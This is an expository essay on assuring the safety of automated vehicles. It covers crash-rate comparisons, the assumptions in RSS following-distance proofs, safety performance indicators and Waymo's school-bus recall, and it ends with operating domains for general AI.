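A comparison with average traffic can also credit the driving software with safety gains that come from other features of the car. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same new car might be safer with a person driving it. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Some evidence suggests that a risk subsidy does not explain Waymo's results. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found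 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving recent car models.

Harm to particular groups is harder to rule out, because each group is involved in only a fraction of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but they based this estimate on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been less than half the human rate or more than three times as high. The comparison became clearer with more miles. Waymo's figures to June 2026 include 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers.

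This is good evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk onto cyclists as a whole. It cannot rule out a greater danger to smaller groups, such as road workers or children near school buses. To compare Waymo with human drivers on those risks, researchers would need to know how often human drivers pass roadworks and stopped school buses, which ordinary mileage data do not record.

The reply to Koopman and Widen is that average harm measures how many people are killed and injured, and that delay also leads to deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports a similar argument from the surgeon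 Jonathan Slotkin. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and Slotkin thinks Waymo's results call for similar urgency.

This reply is strong against anyone who would keep robotaxis off the road because of a single crash. It is weaker against Koopman and Widen, because a company can often correct the harm to one group while keeping the overall benefit. If robotaxis endanger children near school buses, the company can change how the vehicles respond to school buses, or keep them away from schools at certain hours, and still run the rest of the service. The medical comparison is also limited because a robotaxi's software keeps changing after it is tested, unlike a drug after its trial.

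In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats average safety as only one of the safety constraints a vehicle must meet. This seems the better approach, although the constraints that protect small groups will usually take the longest to test with crash data. A developer can get an earlier answer by counting dangerous behaviour instead of crashes. For example, an operator that counts how often its taxis illegally pass stopped school buses can find and correct the problem before a taxi hits a child.

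## Testing the assumptions behind a mathematical safety proof

A mathematical proof can also reduce the driving needed to test a claim. It covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including situations no test vehicle has encountered, so the developer can concentrate on collecting data about the assumptions.

Engineers often write such results in assume-guarantee form, which states that if the environment satisfies A, the component guarantees G. For example, if no vehicle ahead brakes harder than a certain limit (A), the automated vehicle never hits one from behind (G). A proof establishes this conditional, which remains true even if A is false, but then the proof doesn't show whether G holds. Only observation can show whether real roads and drivers satisfy A.

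Some assumptions concern other parts of the same vehicle, and the developer can prove those too. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) works through an emergency-braking system in which the vehicle-response component assumes the supervising component will keep commanding motion from time to time. The supervising component guarantees this, so the developer can combine the two proofs and drop the assumption. Assumptions about the outside world remain, because no component guarantees them.

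Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the bridge between a model and the real system. If the model has a property, and the assumptions connecting the model to the world hold, then the real system has the property too. In a safety case, the argument might look like this:

- The vehicle almost never runs into the vehicle ahead.
  - If the assumptions hold, a vehicle that follows the rule never hits the vehicle ahead (mathematical proof).
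  - The vehicle's software follows the rule (code analysis and tests).
  - The assumptions hold within the ODD, with rare exceptions (traffic data, road measurements and SPIs).
  - The exceptions add only an acceptable amount of risk (simulations and crash data).

The proof supports only the first sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that assumptions about the environment are often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system, so the third sub-claim deserves at least as much attention as the first.

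### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with proofs of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules are meant to guarantee that a vehicle never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. They do not rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

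One of the rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

- *d*: the gap between the front of the following vehicle and the back of the vehicle ahead
- *v* and *u*: the speeds of the following vehicle and the vehicle ahead
- ρ: the following vehicle's response time
- *a*: the most the following vehicle might accelerate during that time
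- *b*: the least deceleration the following vehicle will achieve when it then brakes
- *B*: the hardest the vehicle ahead will brake

The first two terms give the distance the following vehicle covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the vehicle ahead travels while it brakes.

To see why the rule works, suppose the gap is exactly *d* when the vehicle ahead brakes at *B*. If the following vehicle responds as late and as weakly as the assumptions allow, the two stop just as they would touch. If the vehicle ahead brakes more gently, or the follower brakes harder, they stop with room between them. The rule therefore lets a vehicle drive normally while the gap is larger than *d*. Once the gap becomes too small, the vehicle must brake within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has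 stopped with too small a gap, it must not start moving. Each dangerous moment begins from a gap that was safe just before, so the same argument applies however long the trip is. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of RSS's rule for following traffic in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which software controls continuous motion.

As an example, take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s²:

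*d* = 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 39.1 ≈ 30 metres

If the car ahead can in fact brake at 10 m/s², its stopping distance falls from 39.1 to 31.3 metres, and the following car needs a gap of about 38 metres. With a gap of 30 metres, it could hit the stationary car at about 35 km/h. This collision would not disprove the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the car ahead cannot brake that hard.

A false assumption does not always lead to a crash. If the following car brakes at 7 m/s² and was not accelerating, it needs a gap of only 26 metres, even behind a car that brakes at 10 m/s². Crash counts would therefore miss many violations of the assumption, so it is better to count hard braking directly.

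The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the following car brakes less hard than the car ahead (*b* < *B*). This inequality appears in the proof but not in the statement of the result. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that without it, the formula can allow a crash. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can manage only 5 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car would stop well short of the lorry's final position. But the car is still accelerating when the lorry starts to slow down, so it needs a gap of about 2.9 metres to avoid a collision while both are moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases.

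### What the symbols conceal

RSS treats *b* and *B* as fixed numbers, but they depend on the vehicles, the road and the weather. Koopman and colleagues list many ways these values can change.

On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so a car that can brake at 6 m/s² on level ground manages about 5.5. If the car ahead has already reached level ground, the minimum gap in the example rises from 30 to 35 metres. Cornering also leaves less grip for braking. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total and the bend requires 4, about 5.7 is left for braking (the two forces act at right angles, so √(7² − 4²) ≈ 5.7).

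Worn tyres, overheated brakes or water on the brakes can reduce *b*, while better tyres or brakes fitted after purchase can increase *B*. The road surface can also affect two cars differently in the same place. Koopman and colleagues describe a car braking hard on wheel tracks cleared of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. An average measurement of the road's grip would not reveal this difference.

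The vehicle must also measure its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. If it measures the other car's speed as 27 m/s when it is really 25, it will overestimate that car's stopping distance and accept a gap of 23.5 metres instead of 30. An 8% error in one measurement removes more than a fifth of the safe distance. Filtering out errors helps, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, so a proof about real vehicles can't be perfect.

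### Choosing the values

Some of the values are judgments about what is reasonable to expect from other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that regulators should set them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a driver model, based on a UN regulation, that assumes the other vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 9.8 m/s² but that some on public roads probably do, so a limit of 7 or 8 m/s² is not a physical maximum.

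Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in certain scenarios. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, a 2024 companion document covers how to choose and validate values for these assumptions.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to recorded traffic to obtain numerical limits. Recordings are a sensible starting point, but the hardest braking in a recording shows only that drivers brake at least that hard. A longer recording, or one from another city, might contain harder braking, which is one reason to keep measuring after release.

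### Three assumptions, three indicators

The table turns three assumptions from the example into ODD limits and SPIs, with invented thresholds. It includes a measurement assumption because weather affects how well the sensors work.

| Assumption | ODD limit | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | The same limit, as an assumption about behaviour | Vehicles ahead that brake harder | 1 per million km |
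| The vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² or more | Dry, paved roads at 3 °C or above, with slopes of up to 5% | Full-braking events and brake tests below 6 m/s² | 1 in 1,000 |
| The vehicle overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by no more than 0.5 m/s | Visibility of at least 150 m and no rain | Larger overestimates, found by reconstructing samples of recorded trips | 1 in 10,000 measurements |

The third assumption requires the developer to add about 1.6 metres to every gap the rule calculates, because an error of 0.5 m/s reduces the gap by that much. The second requires some margin in the brakes, because a vehicle that can only just brake at 6 m/s² on level ground would fall short on a slope.

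The proof requires each assumption to hold without exception, but the SPIs allow rare exceptions, so the safety case has to justify how often they can occur. Suppose the safety case allows one crash per 100 million km caused by a vehicle ahead braking unexpectedly hard. If simulations suggest that 1 in 100 such braking events would cause a crash, it can allow one event per million km, which is the threshold in the table.

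About 3 million km without an event, or two months of driving for the city taxi service, would support this threshold with 95% confidence. That is a hundredth of the distance needed to test the crash rate directly. As with near misses, this reduction depends on the assumed ratio of crashes to events, but here it also depends on the software following the rule.

The SPIs also help with diagnosis. If only the first of the three indicators is over its limit, the developer should start by reconsidering the assumption about other drivers, and perhaps increase the gap.

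The second indicator is the hardest to measure. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² shows that the road and brakes can slow the vehicle at that rate, but not whether they can slow it at 6 m/s². Koopman and colleagues suggest that vehicles could occasionally test their brakes. An operator could do this with empty vehicles on clear roads, but would need to test on many roads because grip varies.

The first assumption has a similar difficulty, because the vehicle can record how hard the car ahead braked but not how hard it could have braked. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes more generally that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly during operation, and cautions that calibrating a threshold with data does not make it a formal guarantee.

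### Monitoring a verified controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) checks the assumptions behind a proof about driving software while the software runs. It studies the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller steers a car towards a series of target points along a planned route. The full controller was too complicated to prove correct, so Ishii proved properties of a simpler model in KeYmaera X. The proof applies to the real controller only while the car's position, speed, steering and acceleration satisfy certain conditions.

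Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators, and divided the results into thousands of short stretches. The car had to come within 0.2 metres of each target, at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the planned one. The conditions held throughout 84% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. The car reached the target in all of these stretches.

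The proof gave no assurance for the remaining 16% and 23% of stretches. Some of these did not meet the proof's conditions at the start. Others met them at first but violated them later. In the detailed simulator, the car missed about nine in ten of the targets in this second group, so a violated condition was a useful warning.

The results also show that a stronger guarantee can apply less often. When Ishii required the car to come within 5 centimetres of the target instead of 20, the share of stretches covered by the proof in the detailed simulator fell from 77% to 44%. A developer who reports the stronger theorem would mislead readers unless the safety case also states how often the theorem's conditions hold, which would make a good SPI.

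Ishii's experiment leaves out much of what matters on the road. Its conditions cover the car's own movement but not the behaviour of other drivers, and a script checked them after each run. The analysis also excludes 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other that produced no logs because planning or control failed.

When engineers write a monitor separately from the proof, it may check a slightly different assumption from the one the proof relies on. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier work that avoids this by using the same formal statement of an environment assumption in the verification and as the run-time monitor. This only works for assumptions that someone has stated.

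### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

An unstated assumption has no ODD limit or SPI. Suppose the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle that was hidden from view. In the example with 30 metres between the cars, the following car needs up to 69 metres to stop. If the car ahead swerves 20 metres before the stationary vehicle, the following car has only about 50 metres (ignoring the length of the car ahead) and could hit the vehicle at more than 50 km/h. All three indicators could stay within their limits, because the car ahead never braked, the brakes worked and the speed measurement was accurate.

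Koopman and colleagues list this manoeuvre among the events that could violate RSS's assumptions. Others include a boulder that falls in front of the car ahead and stops it faster than its brakes could, a spilled cargo of slime eels that makes the road slippery, and a car that slides backwards down an icy hill. A developer can add indicators only for the events they have thought of.

After reviewing 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance for computer-controlled physical systems, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin conclude that many analyses implicitly assume accurate sensing. They collected 423 assumptions from the papers and labeled each with one or more subjects. More than half of the labels concerned the model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. IEEE's standard on assumptions explicitly excludes errors of perception and prediction, so a developer who follows it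 still has to address those errors elsewhere.

Perception errors can make a correct safety rule useless. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never established a path for the pedestrian. A safety rule that depends on where others are heading cannot work without that information. More generally, an action can pass a safety check and still be dangerous if the system's model of the world is wrong.

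### Worst cases and micro-ODDs

A developer who doubts an assumption can choose a more cautious value. In the extreme case, the developer could set *B* to infinity and treat every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. The minimum gap in the example would rise from 30 to 69 metres. If every vehicle is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane could then carry about 1,200 vehicles an hour instead of 2,600. Other drivers would probably also move into the gaps, and the automated vehicle would have to keep slowing down to restore them.

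Bad weather can greatly increase the gap a car must keep from the one ahead. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps at 25 m/s for different levels of grip. A car that can brake at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) or more needs about 40 metres behind one that can brake at up to 1 g. On ice, where it might manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A single rule safe enough for ice would make the car unusable on dry roads.

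One proposal is to divide the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits and its own proof. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. The vehicle keeps the following distance set for the micro-ODD it estimates it is in, and can switch in advance, such as before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. If conditions fall outside every normal micro-ODD, the vehicle switches to a defensive one, in which it will usually stop.

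The proof for each micro-ODD can then be exact, leaving uncertainty only about whether the vehicle has chosen the right one. That choice can have its own SPI in the safety case, such as how often later data show that the road was more slippery than the chosen micro-ODD allowed. But a wrong choice can be very dangerous. On ice, a car using the dry-road micro-ODD would keep a distance of 40 metres when it needs hundreds. The vehicle's estimate of which conditions apply may also be uncertain, as *CUBICS* notes about rain and darkness.

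*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. A model uses camera images to label the road as dry, wet or snowy and to judge visibility, and the system adjusts RSS's limits accordingly. In simulation, the car completed every trial. However, the formal limits are reliable only if the labels are accurate, and the model updates the labels every two seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 50 metres.

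*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate compartments by making grip an input to the safety calculation. Sahin and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate which states still allow a car to stay within its lane boundaries, for any level of grip in a wide range. The system overrides the driver or controller when necessary. In tests with a full-size car near the limit of its grip, the car stayed within the boundaries in every session. Sahin and colleagues do not treat this as a proof, because the network only approximates the calculation. The system also needs the right value for grip, because if the value is too high, the system may wrongly conclude that the car can still recover.

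### Simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on the AI's picture of the world. A guard is an additional component that checks what the main system does and intervenes if necessary, but if it uses the same AI-generated picture, it will share that picture's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend a backup guard that engineers can design and verify by conventional methods, such as a radar connected to the emergency brakes, which in effect brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path.

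That rule causes unnecessary stops, so Bloomfield and Rushby would put a second AI-based safety system between the main system and the guard, so the vehicle could change lanes before the guard has to act. They compare this with nuclear power stations, where a limitation system keeps the plant within safe bounds so that the emergency shutdown system is needed less often.

They also adapt micro-ODDs to this purpose. A vehicle could have several backup guards, each designed for particular conditions, instead of one for all conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway might need cameras with a longer range, conventional image processing and speed control. A separate detector would select the guard. Engineers would have to verify the detector too, but recognising the type of situation may be easier than identifying everything in it.

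This approach has two main weaknesses. Rear-end crashes are only one kind of accident, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking did not help at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard also depends on the physical environment. Radar may detect a stationary car that the AI has missed, but if the road is icy and the guard is set for braking at 6 m/s², it will brake too late. A developer who adds a guard therefore needs fewer assumptions about perception, but still needs the ODD limit and the SPI for grip.

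## From a violated indicator to a repair

If deceleration falls below 6 m/s² in more than 1 brake test in 1,000, the claim about the taxis' brakes is false. The results don't show whether the cause is worn pads, a poor road surface or a faulty sensor. The operator has to find the cause and decide what the taxis may do in the meantime. UL 4600 requires developers to use SPI violations to improve the item, and Ratiu and colleagues describe the conditions that must hold for this process to keep a safety case valid.

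Their top claim is that the company uses its SPIs to maintain the safety case throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it:

- The company defines enough suitable SPIs and keeps them up to date.
- It collects violations reliably and analyses them in time.
- It responds adequately to what it finds.

The idea of a safety case that changes with experience is older than UL 4600. Ratiu and colleagues credit Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) with the term "dynamic safety cases", which refers to an approach meant to assure safety throughout a system's life. Ratiu and colleagues think this early work did not explain how to define the monitors, connect a violation to the safety case or respond to it. SPIs help connect a violation to the safety case because each SPI already belongs to a claim.

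### Following one violation

Suppose the invented city taxi service finds 150 passes closer than 1 metre among 500,000 passes in a month. That rate, 3 in 10,000, is three times the limit and far too high to be due to chance.

The operator first needs to collect the location, the taxi's speed, the sensor recordings and the software version for each close pass. Suppose 110 of the 150 happened beside bus stops, and nearly all of those involved taxis running the newest software. Engineers can then replay the recordings with the old and new versions. They might find that the new version predicts that people at a bus stop will stay on the pavement, so it leaves them less room.

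Ratiu and colleagues call for a root-cause analysis of every violation. When a lagging indicator exceeds its limit, analysts should also revise their estimate of the risk. When a leading indicator exceeds its limit, they should estimate what losses could follow and how soon. They should look for trends and for links with non-SPI data, such as hard braking.

The time available to repair a fault depends on how much the fleet drives. The taxi service covers 50,000 km a day. If the fault injures someone once per million km, the service should expect an injury every 20 days, and a fleet ten times as large should expect one every two days. If a software update takes 30 days, the expected number of injuries before it arrives is 1.5 in the small fleet and 15 in the large one. Both operators therefore need to restrict their taxis while engineers work on the update.

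Ratiu and colleagues describe three types of response, and one violation may call for all of them:

- **Changing the operation.** The operator can lower speeds, keep the taxis out of certain areas, service them more often or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.
- **Changing the system.** Engineers can correct the software or add training data.
- **Changing the safety framework.** The developer can correct the safety case, improve leading indicators that gave too little warning, or add lagging ones for newly discovered hazards.

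The taxi operator might limit speeds beside bus stops to 20 km/h on the first day and install corrected software a month later. The temporary limit would need its own justification, because it works only if the map shows every bus stop. If the safety case relied on the taxis predicting pedestrians' movements equally well everywhere, the developer would also have to correct it. The developer could also add an SPI for prediction errors at bus stops.

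A developer can also remove a violation by loosening the threshold. This is legitimate if the rest of the argument shows that the risk is acceptable at the new value. But it is the easiest response, so an assessor should look at it closely.

### How the process can fail

Ratiu and colleagues then describe eleven possible weaknesses in their own argument, which they call "challenge claims". Several concern gaps in coverage. For example, the road environment is so varied that perhaps no set of SPIs can detect every way a safety case becomes invalid.

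Nobody can guarantee that a leading indicator will predict losses, or that its warning will come early enough for a repair. For example, if an update weakens braking on cold roads and the first frost comes the next morning, the violations and the crashes may occur at the same time.

Analysts may also fail to find the cause, or find it too late. Even if they find it, the repair may not work, the revised indicators may predict no better than the old ones, and a restriction on the fleet may be too mild.

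Some of the eight meta-SPIs check for gaps in coverage, and the others check for failures later in the process. The table groups all eight under short descriptive names.

| Meta-SPI | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A loss occurs, or a high-level claim fails, with no violation lower in the safety case | Lower-level indicators are missing |
| Backlog | An SPI shows a new violation before analysts have finished with the last one | The operator should take emergency measures at once |
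| Unknown cause | Analysts find no conclusive cause for a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Missed pattern | Violations continue, but correlations and extra data give no insight | The system may have changed unnoticed, or the SPIs may be weak |
| Failed repair | The same SPI shows further violations after the response | The response was ineffective |
| Continuing surprise | High-level violations still come without warning after the developer revises the SPIs | The new indicators predict poorly |
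| Failed restriction | Violations continue although the operator has restricted the fleet | The operator should tighten the restriction, perhaps by grounding the fleet |

Ratiu and colleagues call this argument an initial step and leave testing the meta-SPIs for future work, so there is no evidence yet of how often these indicators would catch a real problem or raise a false alarm.

They also give no thresholds. If a repair reduces the violations caused by a fault from 20 a month to 4, it has removed 80% of them, but whether the repair has failed depends on how many violations the safety case allows. A backlog is equally hard to define for a large fleet, where a second violation could easily occur within an hour of the first.

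Every meta-SPI also depends on someone recording the original events. Ratiu and colleagues do not challenge their sub-claim about dependable collection because they consider it less uncertain than the others. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests this sub-claim deserves more doubt than they give it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped while children get on or off. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The company's internal indicators and thresholds are not public, so the case can be compared with Ratiu and colleagues' process only by using public information.

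Waymo explained the original fault in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Even before the faulty update, its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The update, released on 20 August, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

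**Collection.** Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, about a week after it widely deployed the new software. A car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found this event through its own field monitoring.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), also on 22 September, a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. The recall report gives no location for the event Waymo found, so it is unclear whether this was the same event. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

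Austin's school buses were a third source. All 519 have cameras, and the school district's police sent Waymo tickets. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company must have known about the violations because it paid every ticket on time.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The company was therefore tracking something close to an SPI. The recall report does not mention a threshold or a claim in a safety case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate was actually an SPI.

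On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to install a correction outside the normal release schedule. The company tested it and then installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The school district wanted Waymo to restrict its operation as well. Austin ISD counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

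This would have been a temporary reduction of the ODD, and easy to enforce because it depended only on the time of day. But it would have removed the cars for more than eight hours a day, including when many people commute, and Waymo declined. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo did suspend freeway driving in 2026 after construction-zone failures.

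Five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, so the district thought the software correction was already failing. The five passes are weak evidence of that, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The latest of the 19 recordings dates from 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025), and Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November.

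On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall, which here meant formally reporting a repair the cars had already received. The recall report links the fault to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

### What counts as a violation

Before deciding, the board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The claim that the cars outperform human drivers is different from the claim that they obey the law, and it needs a different SPI.

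Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from at least 10,000 before it installed the cameras. Waymo's 19 are a tiny share of that total, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic, so these counts don't show that they are safer than human drivers.

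On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed for a fair comparison. NHTSA also asked how the company had learned of each incident, which metrics it used to assess safety, and what procedures could lead it to ground the fleet or change the ODD. These questions cover much of the process that Ratiu and colleagues describe.

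If the safety case claims only that Waymo's cars pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, the claim can be true despite some illegal passes. A single pass would refute the stricter claim that a car always stays stopped while the bus's signals are active. The stricter claim seems more suitable when children may be crossing the road, and the meta-SPIs are easier to apply to it.

### Which meta-SPIs would have fired

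If every illegal pass had been an SPI violation, the backlog meta-SPI would have fired on 25 September, the date of the first citation that Waymo linked to the fault. That was three days after the first known event and before Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Under Ratiu and colleagues' scheme, the operator should then have taken emergency measures, such as keeping the cars away from school-bus routes at the relevant hours.

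The failed-repair meta-SPI would have fired on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. The district reported that another car had passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Republic World (2025). That month, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven buses that the district provided. More violations followed, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

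These numbers do not show how much the update helped. Before the update, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have counted about 7.5 in the roughly five school weeks between the end of the installation and mid-January, excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. It counted five. If the update had made no difference, a count of five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time.

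A repeated violation can also have a new cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

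The recall had corrected software that moved the car when it classified the car as being in the way. In January, the car moved after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so the November repair could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. Under UL 4600, the remote assistance service is part of the item if the car's safety relies on it, so the safety case has to cover such mistakes. Possible repairs include sending the assistant a clearer picture and requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus.

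The incident also shows how data collection can fail. If an operator counted illegal passes from the information its cars used to make decisions, the wrong answer would cause this pass to be counted as legal, and no SPI or meta-SPI would register it. The district's cameras recorded it independently. How Waymo counts such events isn't public, but any operator could guard against this error by comparing its counts with those of school districts.

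Earlier violations suggested that there was more than one cause. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any that happened before the August software release must have had a different cause from the one in the recall report.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had completed the recall remedy. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

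The fact that most incidents came after the repair is also weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the repair and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would have happened afterwards, although the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. The real total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. If so, later changes may have solved what the first repair did not, although violations can occur without leading to citations.

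The failed-restriction meta-SPI could not have fired, because Waymo did not restrict its cars around school buses. Whether the coverage-gap meta-SPI would have fired depends on indicators that only Waymo can see. If none of Waymo's lower-level indicators showed a violation before the cars began to pass buses, the set of indicators had a gap.

One indicator that could fill such a gap is the share of stops for a school bus in which the car concludes that it is blocking the bus. A developer could measure this before release by running each new software version on recordings of earlier encounters. The August software would probably have raised the figure before any car drove past a bus, if the recordings included the kinds of encounter that triggered the fault.

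## Stating an operating domain for general AI

An operating domain for general AI needs different attributes from a robotaxi's ODD, because tasks such as drafting a contract or explaining a blood test do not depend on rain or lane markings. The robotaxi's ODD lists the streets the cars will use, so the developer knows to collect recordings of stopped school buses, which use the same streets. The developer of a large language model has no comparable list to guide data collection.

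### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general. The paper, published by the security company Trail of Bits, sorts what an assessor should consider into five categories:

- Application is the field of use. The list has 17 entries, including law, human health and marketing.
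- Users and agents are the people involved. They include those whose data the system uses, those who label its training data, and those who supervise it.
- Vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race, show which groups might suffer more of the harm.
- Assets are things that could be lost or damaged, such as data, money and computing power.

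The assessor picks an application and then looks for hazards in combinations of the other four categories. One of Khlaaf's examples combines human health, end users, training data and race. If the training images for a skin-cancer classifier include too few people with darker skin, the classifier may miss their cancers.

Choosing one of the 17 applications still leaves 6,384 combinations to consider, because the other four categories have 8, 6, 19 and 7 main entries. All 17 applications together give more than 100,000. Khlaaf argues that without an operating domain, the number of possible uses makes the risk of a general model intractable to assess. Developers should therefore assess each intended use separately, because the same fault can have different consequences in different fields.

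Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against the airworthiness requirements that apply to it. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf thinks it would be equally unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task before assessing any one use.

The comparison with aircraft supports assessing one use at a time, but it has a limit. An aircraft maker decides what the aircraft is for, and passengers cannot change that, whereas a company that sells access to a general model may not know what its customers will build with it.

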